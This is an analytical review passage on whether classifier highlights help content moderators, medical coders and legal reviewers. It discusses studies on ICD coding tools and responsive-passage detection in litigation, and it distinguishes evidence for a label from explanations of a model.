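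The moderators were not significantly less accurate on the posts with added errors. This is encouraging because highlights for a wrong label had made crowdworkers less accurate on beer reviews. However, each moderator saw only 80 posts with each kind of error per display, and the answers counted as correct came from crowdsourced annotations, which are a doubtful standard for judging professionals.

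The moderators' comments suggest why the errors did little harm. They said they used the phrases as a guide but still had to read the post for context. Reading the post would protect them from bad highlights, but it also limits how much time good ones can save. They said that in their regular work they are most often unsure because of slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context. A moderator cannot learn what a slang term means from seeing it coloured. Even so, 84% preferred the labelled phrases to the other displays, and 60% said they used them consistently, compared with 8% for the policy text.

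### What coders accept as evidence

Medical coders read hospital records and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which determine how much the hospital is paid. In *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked coders to judge text that software had picked out to support a neural network's suggested codes. The network suggested codes based on the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The researchers scored the words in these summaries in two ways. The first used the network's attention weights, which are computed separately for each code. The second trained a simple linear model for each code to imitate the network, then used that model's word weights. For both methods, the software found the four consecutive words with the highest average score and displayed them with five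 more words on either side.

Six certified coders and two people with no coding experience rated the resulting snippets for 3,813 suggested codes, without knowing which method had produced each snippet. The table shows the share they rated informative or highly informative.

| Source of the snippet | Lay raters | Certified coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 79.75% | 62.34% |
| Linear imitation | 57.25% | 9.36% |

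The lay raters found more than half of the linear models' snippets useful, while the coders found fewer than a tenth useful. The two groups also disagreed about individual snippets, and both chose only 39% of the attention snippets that at least one group rated highly informative. Two lay raters can't represent all untrained readers, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask crowdworkers whether highlights in specialist text make sense.

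For one code, tooth decay, the four top-scoring words were "and right heart catheterization" by attention and "s p exploratory laparotomy", an abdominal operation, by the linear model. Both snippets mention dental extractions only because the software added the surrounding words. A coder could still have found the snippets useful because they led her to the right part of the record, but an engineer would want to know why words about the heart scored highest for a code about teeth.

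An engineer can't tell from the ratings whether a snippet that coders call irrelevant comes from a bad scoring method or correctly shows that the network relies on irrelevant words. The linear models were also less accurate than the network they imitated (F1 score of 0.46 versus 0.59), so their weights may not describe the network well. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the snippets made coders faster or more accurate.

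Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, compared highlights with passages that professional coders had marked as evidence for each code. The records average around 2,000 words and a marked passage only about two, so even a highlight near the right place could save a coder a lot of searching. The researchers scored words by combining attention weights with gradient times input, because they considered LIME and KernelSHAP too computationally demanding. With the best network, the highlights included at least one marked token in roughly 80% of 586 cases, but exact matches were much less common. Where there was no overlap, two of the researchers compared the wording and found that about half of the highlights meant the same as the marked passage. For example, a record may mention "hypertension" in four places while the coder marked only one.

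The 80% figure covers a different set of cases from those a coder would see at work. It includes more than 200 cases in which the network had failed to suggest the correct code, so a working system would have shown no highlight. It also leaves out every code that the network suggested wrongly, because the coders had marked no evidence for those. A convincing highlight could do the most harm when the suggested code is wrong. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong suggestions they have left out.

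Their advice to developers is more practical:

- Highlight whole words, because a fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin" may be incomprehensible alone.
- Remove repeated highlights if coders don't want them.
- Convert words in capitals before scoring. The software cut "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine pieces, and both networks that the researchers examined closely failed to highlight the relevant ones.
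- Pay coders to mark evidence for training only if highlights must match it exactly. A network trained without marked evidence did nearly as well, although the developers still used some to decide how high a score had to be for highlighting.

This is sensible advice for making highlights easier to read, but no coder used the highlights in the study.

### Coding tools in hospitals

Some researchers have measured coders' work with complete AI tools. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, ran a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coders at a hospital in Taiwan. Each week, a schedule assigned every coder to manual coding or to one of three AI models. One model, a hierarchical attention network, highlighted key terms for the codes it suggested. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose this kind of network for an earlier study at the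 same hospital, partly because its attention weights could show which words and sentences were important.

Across 10,688 records, coders were faster with every model than without AI. They saved the least time with the model that highlighted terms, and were less likely to rate it positively or neutrally than the best-liked model. But the highlighting model was also by far the least accurate, with an F1 score of 0.22 during the trial, compared with 0.75 for the best-liked model. Coders may therefore have disliked its suggestions but still found its highlights useful.

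The time saving is surprising for such an inaccurate model. The highlights may have helped, but coders may also have become faster during the trial for some other reason, such as a lighter workload. They used AI for 37% of records in October and 91% in December, so the manually coded records came disproportionately from the early weeks. Any such speedup would therefore have looked like an effect of AI. The researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust for this.

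Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a tool that simply listed five to seven suggested codes. Fifteen participants coded ten long notes and ten short ones, using the tool for one set and working manually for the other. The tool reduced the median time on long notes by 46%, or about two minutes, but made no significant difference on short notes. Participants were somewhat more accurate with the tool on both long and short notes, but the differences could have been due to chance. A list of likely labels can therefore save professionals considerable time on long documents, which leaves less time for a heat map to save.

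With the system described in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight medical coders raised their median F1 score from 0.83 to 0.92 but got no faster. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that their tool cut coding time by an average of 40% and raised senior coders' F1 scores from 0.72 to more than 0.93. The tool included a heat map, but it also retrieved similar past records and let coders adjust how confident the model had to be before it suggested a code.

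All four trials compared a tool with manual coding, so none of them isolates the benefit of a heat map.

### Finding the passage in a legal document

In American lawsuits, lawyers have to find the documents that are "responsive", meaning that they fall within the scope of a formal request. A long email can be responsive because of a single sentence, so software that finds the sentence could spare a lawyer from reading the rest. Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues tested this on documents from a real case in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019). Lawyers had marked the passage that made each document responsive, and the researchers used 23,791 documents with marked passages of 10 to 249 words.

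The researchers used a logistic regression on word counts, not a neural network. To find the important passage, the software cut each document into overlapping pieces, ran the classifier on each piece as if it were a whole document, and displayed the highest-scoring pieces. They also trained a separate passage model on the passages the lawyers had marked. They counted a success if a displayed piece overlapped at all with the marked passage.

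Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, repeated the test on the same documents with a stricter standard. The displayed piece and the marked passage had to overlap by more than half the length of the shorter one. The table shows recall, the share of documents for which the software found the marked passage.

| Pieces displayed | Classifier, any overlap | Passage model, any overlap | Classifier, stricter standard |
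|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 words | 44% | 48% | 35% |
| Five of 50 words | 75% | 79% | 69% |
| One of 200 words | 60% | 45% | 54% |
| Five of 200 words | 89% | 88% | 88% |

The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because five overlapping pieces of 200 words cover at least 600 of the 970 words in the average responsive document. Five pieces of 50 words are a better test because they cover only 150 to 250 words. They still include the marked passage in about 70% of documents, even by the stricter standard.

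None of these researchers measured a lawyer's speed or accuracy. Chhatwal and colleagues instead use word counts to estimate how much reading a lawyer can skip. A lawyer who reads only the top 50-word piece skips about 920 words per document, or 95% of the text. The software found the marked passage in 44% of cases, but she doesn't know in advance which ones. If she stops when the piece shows that the document is responsive and otherwise reads the rest, she skips 920 words in 44% of the documents and none in the others, an average of about 405 words, or 42% of the text. She skips nothing in documents that the classifier has wrongly flagged, because she has to read those to the end.

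Even a 42% saving would be valuable to companies that spend millions of dollars on document review. But the estimate needs a trial with working lawyers, preferably run by researchers with no stake in the result. Several members of both teams work for Ankura, a consultancy that has built the method into its document-review product.

### Evidence for a label and explanations of a classifier

Fact-checkers need evidence that they can show to readers. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports interviews with professional fact-checkers and journalists about the explanations they need from automated tools. The interviews covered how participants explain their own decisions and how they understand the way their tools work. These are separate questions, but research on highlights often treats them as one. An interview study can't show whether heat maps help.

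Evidence is text that supports the label, whether or not the classifier used it. A reader can judge it by comparing the document with the policy, coding rules or legal request, without knowing anything about the classifier. An explanation is a claim about what produced the classifier's output, so checking it requires running the classifier or examining its internals. The passage model that Chhatwal and colleagues trained was better than the document classifier at finding short passages of evidence, but it could not explain the classifier's labels because it played no part in producing them.

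The two scores that Mahoney and colleagues compared in 2019 come close to separating these questions:

passage score = score(passage alone)

removal score = [score(document) − score(document without passage)] / score(document)

The passage score is the classifier's estimate of whether the passage would be responsive if it stood alone. The removal score measures how much the document's score depends on the passage. Suppose an email has two paragraphs about a merger, each of which would score 0.90 alone. The whole email also scores 0.90, and removing either paragraph lowers this only to 0.85. A lawyer needs to see just one of them, and she could find it by its high passage score. The removal score of each is only about 0.06, because the other paragraph keeps the document's score high.

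On the real documents, with 50-word pieces, each score ranked the marked passage first about a third of the time, but often on different documents. Of the documents where at least one score ranked the passage first, both did so in only 59%.

A passage can also contradict the label given to the whole document. Mahoney and colleagues trained a classifier to find emails about protecting manatees among the published emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One long exchange scored 35 out of 100, below the cutoff of 50, so the classifier labelled it not responsive. But one passage, which objected to speedboat races where manatees live, scored 87 on its own. The rest, mostly about administrative matters, had lowered the overall score. An explanation of the label "not responsive" would point to the administrative text, but a lawyer needs to see the passage about manatees. The researchers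 observed similar cases in real lawsuits and suggest searching rejected documents for high-scoring passages. This may be a better use of the method than explaining labels that are already right.

Confusing the two questions can make a result look stronger than it is. In *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023) trained new passage models on the document classifier's own top-scoring passages, without asking lawyers to mark any text. Without marked passages, they could not calculate recall, so they removed the passages each model selected and measured how far the classifier's score for the document fell. In three legal matters, the score fell by an average of 0.70, 0.31 and 0.52 when the simpler of two new methods selected the passages, compared with 0.47, 0.31 and 0.34 when the classifier selected them.

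The researchers conclude that the new models were better at finding responsive passages. But a fall in the score shows only that the classifier depended on the removed text. It doesn't show that a lawyer would accept the text as evidence. The new models also removed about 1.4 to 2 times as much text, which the researchers acknowledge partly explains the larger falls. Again, they did not test how quickly or accurately lawyers worked.

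In medical coding, a highlight can accurately show which words a network relied on and still be poor evidence for the code. Beckh and colleagues found networks that highlighted both "shingles" and "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, for the shingles code, and both "depression" and "anxiety" for the depression code. Doctors also prescribe acyclovir for other illnesses, so a coder can't justify the shingles code from the drug alone and would be better off if the software highlighted only "shingles".

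An auditor needs to see the drug name. If the network has learned to treat acyclovir as a sign of shingles, it may suggest the wrong code for a patient who takes the drug for something else. The auditor could check by deleting "shingles" from the record and seeing whether the network still suggests the code. If a developer hid drug names to simplify the display, it would help the coder, but the auditor would have no reason to run that check.
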